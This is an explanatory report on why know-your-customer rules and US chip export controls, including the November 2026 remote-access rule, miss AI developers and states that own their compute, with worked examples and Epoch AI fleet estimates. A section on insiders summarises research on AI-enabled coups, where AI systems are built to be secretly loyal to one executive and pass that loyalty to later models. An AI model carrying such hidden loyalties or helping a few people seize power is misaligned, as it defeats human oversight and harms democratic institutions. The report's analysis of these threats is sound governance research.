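# Why customer checks on computing power miss AI developers and states that own their compute

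## What customer checks on computing power are and whom they were built to find

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to establish who a customer is, and sometimes what the customer intends, before or while serving it. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. In 2023 Microsoft called for similar rules for companies that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) turned the idea into a detailed proposal to the US government. American export controls on AI chips, which date from October 2022, similarly require a seller to consider who the foreign buyer is before shipping the chips.

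All these rules depend on an event, such as a sale, an export or the opening of an account, at which one party must check another. No such event occurs when a company trains AI on machines it already owns or a government uses its own supercomputer.

### Computing power as a place to watch

"Compute" is the usual shorthand for computing power used to train or run AI. In training, a developer runs vast amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A training run is one such computation, whether it produces a new model or improves an existing one. Inference means using a finished model, for example to answer a question in a chat. Engineers measure both in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. They give the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second.

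AI computing power comes from AI chips, which are specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100. Developers wire thousands of them into a cluster that works as a single system, usually inside one large data centre, because moving data over long distances takes time. Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that anyone who wants to use such chips must either possess them or, more commonly, rent time on them from a cloud company. A company that lets others use its AI chips is a compute provider. A compute owner is anyone who owns or controls a large number of AI chips, whether or not they let others use them.

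Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute suits regulators better than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people:

- Outsiders can detect it. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling, and by one estimate the world had only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023.
- Whoever holds a chip can shut others out of it, in the crudest case by pulling the plug. Data and algorithms, once public, cost almost nothing to copy.
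- Inspectors can count chips, and each model has a known speed.
- Very few firms make them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. These figures are from early 2024 or before, and market shares move.

The same paper acknowledges that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. Somebody with access to the machines has to monitor them and report what they are running, and most data centres also do a good deal of work unrelated to AI. When one firm rents chips to another, both know roughly how much computing took place, so a regulator can compare their accounts. If a firm uses its own chips, the regulator has only that firm's account.

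### What banks check, and who checks the banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the Group of Seven set up in 1989, writes the international standard for customer checks in finance. Its Recommendation 10 bars banks from keeping anonymous accounts. Banks must carry out the checks, formally called customer due diligence, when they take on a client, when a one-off transaction passes 15,000 dollars or euros, and when they have grounds for suspicion. If a check fails, the bank must turn the client away or end the relationship, and should consider reporting the client to the authorities, according to *Recommendation 10* as published by FATF's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF.

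Egan and Heim list the duties under US law: run a customer identification programme, assess risk, look harder at riskier clients, identify the people who ultimately own a corporate client, keep monitoring, and report suspicious activity. They also draw two warnings from the history of these rules. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers also adapted. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, people split their money into smaller sums, a practice known as structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim also cite an estimate that compliance cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022.

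Know-your-customer (KYC) checks don't show whether a bank is managing its own money well. A bank that makes reckless bets on its own account has no customer to identify, and it may collapse with its KYC files in order. Supervisors address that risk through a separate body of rules. The Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) contains 29 principles, the first thirteen of which concern the powers, responsibilities and functions of supervisors themselves. The Financial Stability Institute's summary, *Core principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), describes the principles as minimum standards for every bank in every jurisdiction. They apply to a bank regardless of whom it serves.

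Proposals for AI have mostly adopted banking's customer checks without adding something like bank supervision for compute owners.

### The proposal of 2023

Egan and Heim wanted customer checks to serve two purposes. The first was to close a gap in the export controls. A Chinese company that could not buy the restricted chips could still use them over the internet, and US cloud companies had no duty to find out who their customers were. They opposed a blanket ban on such access, partly because renting gives the US government more precise control than selling does. A provider can cut off a customer at any time, but nobody can recall a chip after export. The second purpose was to give the government early warning of developers and sudden advances it did not know about, and some practical knowledge of the industry it might have to regulate.

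Their first recommendation was a threshold, so that only developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, would be checked. They suggested starting at the amount of compute used to train models like GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million, and revising the figure regularly. Providers can estimate a customer's compute use from billing records. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a customer with 10,000 of them for thirty days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Actual use is lower because chips are idle while data is being moved. Where a customer's needs are uncertain, the provider would set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would end access for a customer that reached it without completing the checks.

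Under the second recommendation, the provider would collect the customer's registration papers, the identities of its directors and beneficial owners, and a general statement of what the computing is for, and would check these against official registries. It would keep records and watch for use that does not fit the stated purpose. It would also report customers that match a high-risk profile, for example because they have close ties to a country of concern, have funding of unclear origin, or request far more compute than the leading models of the day require.

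Egan and Heim also recommended that the US create a new unit in the Department of Commerce to design and enforce the scheme, and that it try to bring other countries into it. They feared that if the US acted alone, customers who value privacy would turn to providers elsewhere.

Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme would miss some things. It leaves out inference. It also misses, by design, dangerous models that need little compute, such as specialised ones that could help design chemical weapons, because its threshold is set for frontier models. Providers promise their customers confidentiality and cannot see what a customer's program does, so they would have to infer training from the number of chips, how the customer networks them and the hours of use. Nobody knows a project's total compute in advance either, because developers experiment and start again, and total use can reach two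 to four times what the final training run consumes. Egan and Heim were not very worried about this last problem, since an order for thousands of scarce chips normally goes through a sales team long before the work begins.

The paper also considers companies that own their compute. A box on definitions suggests that large technology companies that use their own AI compute internally might also monitor that use and keep records. The recommendations add that the government would probably need new legal authority to reach such use. The paper leaves the matter to further research, which is understandable because its subject is cloud customers.

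*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines compute providers broadly enough to include firms such as Meta that supply computing mainly to themselves, and argues that an AI company should not escape oversight by labelling its use internal. But know-your-customer (KYC) checks depend on the checker being independent of the customer, and a firm that fills in a customer form about itself has verified nothing. The paper acknowledges this problem where the provider and the developer are one firm or close partners. Both gain from rapid progress in AI, so they have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. The paper proposes outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme, and in the longer run possibly "prudential regulations", the banking term for supervision of the bank itself.

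More recent reviews find further weaknesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)

 points out that a provider's records stop at its own machines and do not cover computing on a customer's premises, and that a customer whom one provider refuses can spread its work over several others. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that the checks suit large customers with long training jobs and fit inference badly, because inference arrives as a flood of small automated requests. Privacy is another worry: *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports the objection that KYC for cloud companies clashes with privacy rules. That objection loses much of its force against an owner, which has no customer's confidence to betray, though it still has trade secrets.

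### Insiders

How much the gap matters depends on what an owner might do unobserved. An owner could produce the same sudden advance that Egan and Heim wanted the government to hear about, which is reason enough to care. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a worse danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that a very small group, or one person, could use such AI to seize power, even in an established democracy, and that the most likely culprits are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

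The argument starts from an old check on power, which is that a coup needs soldiers and officials, and they can refuse to take part. AI systems that replaced them and obeyed one leader would remove that check. An executive at an AI company might also build hidden loyalties into AI. Once AI systems do the company's research, he could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation would pass the loyalty on until an army bought the resulting systems. Or a few people might keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons. Compute matters to this last route because senior figures influence who gets the chips and could steer them towards their own projects.

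All of this assumes AI far beyond what existed when the paper was written. The paper concerns systems that outdo the best human experts in the skills that matter for taking power, and it acknowledges "broad disagreement" about whether and when such systems will arrive. Two of the three routes also require governments or armies to put AI in important positions first. The paper accepts that the examples of hidden loyalties known in 2025 were crude and easy to discover. The show notes to *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Davidson, give a likelihood of 10% over the next thirty years, which is best read as a rough personal judgement. A reader who thinks the likelihood is much lower may still consider the danger serious enough to justify some paperwork.

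*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) distinguishes a deliberate seizure of power from an unintended one, in which governments come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations and whoever controls that AI gradually gains power. A check on customers' intentions would miss the unintended kind, which can happen without anyone planning it.

Identity checks are a poor tool against the people who run the leading AI companies, because their identities are already known and a know-your-customer (KYC) check would find nothing wrong. An AI company that rents chips would at least leave a record of its usage with the provider, while a company that owns its chips holds the only such record.

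Customer checks can miss three kinds of compute owner. A vertically integrated developer, most obviously Google, is an AI developer whose own company owns the data centres it uses and sometimes designs the chips. The hyperscalers are the few largest data-centre companies, among them Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, those that rent out chips would check their customers, but several also build their own AI on the same machines. States are the hardest case because sovereign compute, the AI computing capacity that a state owns, commissions or controls, may serve the government that writes the rules. The Department of Commerce, which would have received the reports under the 2023 proposal, itself answers to a head of state.

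## Finding the event that triggers each rule

Four questions open up most rules about computing power:

1. What event sets the rule off?
2. Whom does somebody then have to examine?
3. What does the examiner have to find out?
4. What follows from the answer?

The steps in a bank's customer check are easy to identify. A new client triggers the check, and the bank establishes who the client is, then opens the account or refuses it.

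The event that triggers a rule deserves the most care. The newest American chip rule is 132 pages long, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), but a company that never encounters the rule's triggering events can ignore nearly all of those pages. Laws in the EU and some American states start from the size of a training run, whether or not a customer is involved, but the American federal rules below all start from an account or a shipment.

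### Opening a cloud account

On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which was meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. It directed the Department of Commerce to write rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Commerce proposed the rules in January 2024.

Under the proposal, a foreign person would trigger the rule by opening or holding an account with an American provider of cloud infrastructure, or with a foreign company that resells its services. The provider would collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses, and would certify to Commerce each year that it has a programme for doing so. Commerce could then restrict accounts from particular countries or people. An American customer would only have to show that it was American.

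The proposal would also require a provider to tell Commerce when a foreign customer's transaction could produce a large AI model useful for malicious hacking. This provision came from Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order on AI that also set up reporting by developers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the provision is probably the weakest part of the proposal now.

A proposed rule is not binding, and Commerce had not issued a final version by mid-2025. Anyone who wants to rely on the text should check whether it has done so since.

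### Shipping a chip

A company that wants to send a controlled item abroad applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS reviews the application under a policy that may lean towards approval or denial. The controls cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change who holds an item or what it is for within one foreign country.

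The October 2022 controls applied to chips, chip-design software, chipmaking machines and foreign products made with American technology. As *United States Announces Export Controls* explains, nearly all high-end chips have some connection to the United States and China had no equivalent of its own, so the controls had a chance of keeping such chips out of China altogether.

A year later BIS tightened its chip export controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) sets out the main changes. BIS added a limit on "performance density" so that buyers could not escape the controls by wiring together many smaller chips. It extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries besides China, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), though with a presumption of approval for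 most buyers there. It also began to examine the buyer's ownership as well as its address. A company anywhere in the world now needed a licence if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. For the rest of this section, "covered company" means a company that meets this test.

A movement of chips triggers the 2022 and 2023 controls. The exporter and BIS then examine the buyer and its parent, and BIS grants or refuses a licence. Keeping the chips with the same holder for the same purpose does not trigger the controls again. Delivery to a company inside the United States does not trigger them either.

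The AI Diffusion Rule would have come closer to examining owners as owners. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the outgoing Biden administration published in January 2025, would have required a licence for advanced chips going to any destination, and would have added a control on exports of the weights, or internal numbers, of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the exceptions. Allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands could receive chips freely. Any single customer elsewhere could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, which is about 1,700 H100s. (TPP, total processing performance, is the measure of chip speed in the export rules.)

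Large data-centre operators could apply for a standing authorisation. To hold the most generous version, an operator would have had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, accept limits on some activities and report to BIS. BIS would have looked at an owner's whole fleet, wherever the chips were and whoever used them, but mainly to check their location. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and no company ever had to comply with it.

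A second rule from the same week, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), survived. It covers foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs. A Chinese designer that could not buy Nvidia's chips might try to have its own made at a foundry in Taiwan. When a foundry or a packaging company ships an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip is a controlled one meant for data centres unless the foundry shows otherwise, largely by establishing who designed the chip and where that designer is headquartered. The rule of November 2026 removed several ways of doing this. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers in some friendly countries, notably Israel, now need individual approval from BIS.

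In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. One is that the recipient runs its own customer checks, to prevent unidentified outsiders from using the chips remotely. A Chinese developer that buys H200s for its own laboratory therefore has to show that it would examine other users, but the checks are not meant to examine its own work. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the policy is hard to enforce and gives China high-end chips that it would not otherwise have.

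### Renting out chips abroad

Under all these controls, a covered company could still rent what it could not buy. The *Toaster* article reports that as the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. BIS had helped to keep renting possible. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity is not subject to the export regulations.

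BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it is binding during the comment period. Comments close on 19 January 2027. The text uses "super intelligence", or SI, where older rules had "artificial intelligence". The rule does several things, and the four questions have different answers for each.

The largest change is a new § 744.24 in the export regulations. Anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". BIS reviews applications case by case.

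TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. Dividing the 12 million threshold by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a tenant crosses it with its 758th H100. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or 223 B300s, both newer Nvidia chips, are enough.

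The threshold limits how much capacity a tenant has at any one time, but not how long the tenant keeps it. At the rate Egan and Heim used in their 2023 proposal, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip, 757 H100s could perform at most about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. In their example, 10,000 chips running for thirty days performed 2.6 × 10²⁵. A tenant could therefore stay below the threshold and do almost as much computing in a year as a large cluster does in a month. Real output would fall well short of these peaks, and a year is a long time to wait in this field, so the threshold does constrain a developer that wants to keep up.

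Chips are counted across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as one system, even if only a digital connection joins them. An operator therefore cannot put 400 chips in each of two connected buildings and treat them as two small arrangements. But the count is per data centre, so a covered company that rents 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators appears to stay within the rule.

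### What the seller must know

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable. On its own, this test would give sellers a reason not to ask about a data centre's customers. In a note to § 744.24, BIS therefore requires the seller to obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

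Holland & Knight notes that BIS also counts access given to a customer from an unlisted country that is training a model for a covered company or supplying one to it. Giving access to a Singaporean start-up with a Chinese client can therefore trigger the licence requirement, so the seller has to examine its customer's customers, and sometimes the people behind them.

Both a sale and a later change in how the chips are used can now trigger the rule. If a foreign data centre starts giving covered companies computing power above the threshold after its chips are installed, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer and the operator needs a licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The operator needs one even if it took no part in the original purchase. Sellers that ship without a licence must warn their buyers about this requirement,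 according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

An exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products to shoppers, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. However, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule's preamble gives operators of these systems only 90 days before they too need a licence, and recommends that operators confirm the exemption is available before relying on it.

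BIS also reinterpreted an older provision, § 744.23(a)(3), which since 2023 has required a licence for chips destined "for" a covered company. BIS now says the provision always covered chips in a third country if a covered company was their exclusive or primary remote user, meaning that it used more than half of the data centre's total compute. BIS also says that companies that read the provision more narrowly should report themselves. Several law firms are sceptical, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

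### Licences by destination

The other main change is that advanced chips, whatever their intended use, now need a licence to enter, or change hands within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk that chips will end up with prohibited users. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that, when deciding on licence applications, BIS considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement.

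BIS's official summary names only the five countries, but Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. The UAE was already on the 2023 list of destinations that need a licence, so the exception may be the main change there. An exporter should check § 742.6 itself before shipping to Abu Dhabi.

Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, need no licence for the five countries, but the exporter must send BIS a monthly report, due on the first business day of the month after each transaction. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the contents as "detailed product information". The report covers what was shipped but not how the recipient uses it.

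### Doubts about authority, and the case for the rule

BIS may not have the power to do all of this. Congress gave it authority over exports of goods, software and technology, and renting out a chip sends none of these to the tenant. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new legislation to control remote access.

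Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed a first version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* records that the House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026. Industry groups and foreign governments were wary of such a broad power over an international service, while some supporters thought the bill too narrow. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill was still not law when WilmerHale wrote in mid-November, and it will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

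BIS has a partial answer. Section 744.24 attaches the licence to the hardware, and the bureau has long restricted exports based on what the buyer will do with the goods. On that view, the rule is what BIS calls "a logical extension" of existing controls. The argument is strongest for new shipments and weakest for operators that bought their chips lawfully years ago. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition those operators' 90-day licences would lift. The case for the destination licences is stronger because they concern physical shipments.

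The November rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because nothing has been exported, so a Chinese company can rent chips in Virginia without triggering it. The Act is also meant to bring certain foreign access to compute hosted in the United States within the export controls, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Until the Act passes, the closest thing to a check on such a company is the 2024 proposal on cloud accounts.

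The rule still does what it was written to do. BIS (2026) gave its purpose as ensuring that companies cannot get round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". It calls for sellers to find out who is renting, discourages them from ignoring warning signs, and continues to apply to the chips after delivery. It also leaves most foreign data centres alone if their customers are ordinary ones. The rule was not written to supervise American developers, and its failure to do so is a reason to write another rule, not to repeal this one.

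| Rule and status | Event | Who is examined | What the examiner must find out | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud identification proposal, January 2024 (not final by mid-2025) | A foreign person opens or holds an account with a US provider or its reseller | The account holder | Identity, payment, contact details | Provider certifies its checks yearly; Commerce may restrict accounts |
| Chip controls of 2022 and 2023 (in force, as amended) | Export, re-export or in-country transfer of a controlled chip | The buyer and its ultimate parent | Destination, headquarters, some end uses | Licence decision; for China, generally a presumption of denial |
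| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced, now rescinded) | Shipment of advanced chips to any country | The buyer, or an operator seeking a standing authorisation | Country, quantity, spread of the operator's chips | Licence, exception or cap |
| Foundry rule, January 2025 (in force, tightened November 2026) | A foundry or packager ships an advanced logic chip | The chip's designer | Headquarters and approval status | Licence, unless the foundry rebuts the presumption |
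| China sales policy, January 2026 | Application to sell H200-class or weaker chips to China or Macau | The recipient | Among other things, whether it checks its own remote users | Case-by-case review |
| Data-centre control, § 744.24 (in force since 19 November 2026) | Shipment to a foreign data centre, or a later change of use there | The data centre, its customers and their owners | Whether covered companies get more than 12 million TPP | Case-by-case licence; failure to disclose counts as knowledge |
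| Five-country licence, § 742.6 (in force since 19 November 2026) | Shipment to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The recipient and its ultimate parent | Where they have their headquarters | Case-by-case licence; for US companies, a monthly report from the exporter |

### One data centre in Malaysia, two owners

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 1,600 H100s for a data centre in Johor and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company based in Beijing. The shipment needs a licence because it is going to Malaysia, whoever the tenant is. The seller also has to ask for the data centre's customer checks, which reveal the tenant. A thousand H100s come to 15.8 million TPP, so § 744.24 requires a licence too. Because the tenant would have 62.5% of the compute, BIS would say the 2023 provision applies as well.

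If the Malaysian company refuses to identify its tenants, the seller is presumed to know any facts about them that would trigger the rule. If the Beijing company arrives a year after the chips do, the Malaysian company must apply for the licence itself. If the Beijing company rents only 700 chips, it has 11.1 million TPP and 44% of the compute, which is below both thresholds, so the only licence still required is the one for Malaysia as the destination.

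Now suppose that a California company owns the building and uses all 1,600 chips to train its own models. It needs no licence for Malaysia. The seller may still ask about customer checks, since § 744.24 has no exception for American operators, and the owner can truthfully reply that it has no customers. The seller reports to BIS each month which chips went to Johor, so an official could add up the reports and estimate the size of the cluster. But nobody asks what the company is training, how large the run is or who inside the company may use the result, and a second shipment of 16,000 chips would prompt no new questions. The company would come under the same rule as the Malaysian operator only if it began renting to covered companies on a large scale.

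A Malaysian owner that used the chips only for its own purposes would face more obstacles, since it would still need the destination licence and BIS could examine the owner before the chips arrived. If the California company built in Texas instead, there would be no export and no monthly report.

Malaysia may introduce its own disclosure requirement. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Vanguard USA is a small outlet, and its report gives no detail on how this would work. If the requirement applies to every data centre, the California company would have to file in Malaysia even if it had no tenants.

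## Testing the rules on developers that own their compute

Of the five AI developers with the most computing power, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX bought) work mostly on chips their parent companies own. No rule on cloud accounts or chip exports would let American officials find out what any of the five does with its chips. The reasons differ between renters and owners, and a change that fixes the rules for renters may do nothing about owners.

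### Who holds the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of the AI industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Almost 4 million of these were in chips that Google designs itself. Epoch AI also estimates that the five American hyperscalers together held 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

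Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s. Real performance also depends on memory, networking and software.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to how developers use compute, because Google rents chips to other companies and Meta uses many of its own to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore separately estimates how much compute each of the five developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

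| Developer | Whose chips it mostly uses | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Google | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Its parent, Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
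| SpaceXAI | Its parent, SpaceX | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 2.9 million H100-equivalents for the two tenants and 3.2 million for the three developers inside a chip owner, or 48% and 52% of the total. The ranges are too wide to tell which group has more. If every estimate were at its low end, the tenants would have 2.1 million and the owners 2.2 million. At the high end, the figures would be 3.9 million and 4.9 million. Those extremes are unlikely because all five estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the evidence doesn't support anything more precise than "about half each". The owners' total also includes some 90,000 H100-equivalents that Meta probably rented.

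Epoch AI released these estimates on 3 September 2026, but they run only to December 2025, and the balance has certainly changed since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Moving Colossus 1 alone from the owners' total to the tenants' would put tenants ahead on the December figures, by 3.2 million to 2.9 million. Other plans would shift the balance back towards owners. xAI was planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and Anthropic reportedly planned to buy a large number of Google's chips, which would make it an owner too.

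The same analysis estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents of AI compute were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use. The five developers would account for less than 40% of that. The rest goes to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video generators and much else, so a large stock of chips does not by itself show that someone is building a frontier model.

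### An owner on its own machines

When Google DeepMind needs more computing power, Google decides how much it gets. Nobody sells anything, opens an account or sends a chip across a border, so nothing triggers the American rules. Meta allocates chips to its own laboratory in the same way.

Developers bought many of these chips from other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 Meta held about 1.8 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia and nearly half a million from AMD. Both suppliers know who bought them. But a delivery inside the United States triggers no export rule, and even a thorough check at the sale would come too early, because chips stay in service for years. A company that honestly says it wants chips for recommending videos may later use them to train a model that nobody had thought of when it ordered them.

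The November 2026 rule requires a licence once a Chinese tenant of a foreign data centre has more than 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s. The median estimate for Google DeepMind, 1,583,000 H100-equivalents, is about 2,100 times that threshold, and Epoch AI's range puts the multiple between 1,300 and 3,400. The units are comparable because both measures start from the same 8-bit speed for an H100.

The comparison shows that size alone does not trigger a check. Google could double its fleet in Virginia without anyone having to examine it under the export rules. This does not make the threshold wrong, since the rule is aimed at companies based in certain countries.

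One American measure, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, required companies that owned or were developing a very large computing cluster to report its existence and location, as Heim and colleagues describe. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast networking between the machines. At the usual rate of 10¹⁵ for an H100, that is 100,000 chips, about the size of the cluster that Meta built in late 2024 to train its next models. A separate duty covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations. When President Trump revoked the order, he removed the only federal duty that would have applied to a developer because of the machines it owned.

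### Owners that design their own chips

Google holds about 3.7 million H100-equivalents in its own TPU chips and about 1.2 million in Nvidia's. About three-quarters of its computing power therefore never appeared in Nvidia's sales records. Amazon also makes its own chips in large numbers, while Epoch AI notes that Meta and Microsoft produce far fewer.

If a government required chip companies to vet their American buyers, Nvidia would have to question Meta, but Google would mostly be vetting itself because it designs its own chips. Google still relies on a foundry to manufacture them, and Epoch AI treats Broadcom as the vendor of Google's TPUs. But only the foundry and the firm that packages the chips have a duty to investigate the designer, and BIS imposed that duty to catch designers hiding a Chinese headquarters. Google's headquarters is in California, so the foundry has no reason to ask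 what the finished chips will compute.

Even if the manufacturer asked how a TPU would be used, it could hardly find out. Google uses some TPUs to train its Gemini models and rents others to Anthropic, and a chip leaving the factory has not yet been assigned to either use.

A foundry can still provide a useful count of chips. The estimate for Google's TPUs ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap larger than the median estimate of Anthropic's entire fleet. Broadcom and the foundry presumably know the number of chips quite exactly. A regulator checking an owner's account of its fleet would do well to ask them, although neither could say how the chips are used.

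Under the exemption for American recipients in Malaysia, Google could be both the exporter and the recipient if it shipped its own TPUs to its own building there. Its monthly report to the government would then describe a delivery to itself.

### Tenants that pass every check

Outside cloud partners own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. In 2026 OpenAI's main providers were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a newer company that specialises in AI computing. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave and SpaceX. Each of these contracts is a natural point for a customer check.

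If Microsoft applied the full scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, OpenAI would pass, and so would Anthropic. Microsoft would collect OpenAI's registration papers, the names of its directors and owners, and a general statement that it wants the chips to train and run AI models. All of this information would be true, and most of it has been reported in the press. OpenAI has no undisclosed owner in a country of concern and no unexplained source of funds. It would request far more compute than other customers do, but Microsoft already knows why.

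The rules the US government has proposed would require even less. Under the 2024 proposal on cloud accounts, OpenAI would only need to show that it is American. Heim and colleagues recommend extending the record-keeping to domestic customers that use frontier quantities of compute. That would fill a gap, but the records would still only identify the customer.

A cloud provider knows how much computing power each customer rents from it. The provider's estimate of this, which Heim and colleagues call "compute accounting", gives an upper limit on the size of any single job the customer could have run there. Within that limit, the customer could have used the computing power for one very large training run, several small ones, or serving models to the public.

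For customers of this size, the limit is too high to rule out much. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference. In 2024 a larger share went to research and development, most of it to experiments rather than final training runs. These proportions matter a great deal for judging how fast a company is advancing, but they come from reports about OpenAI's finances, not from any customer check.

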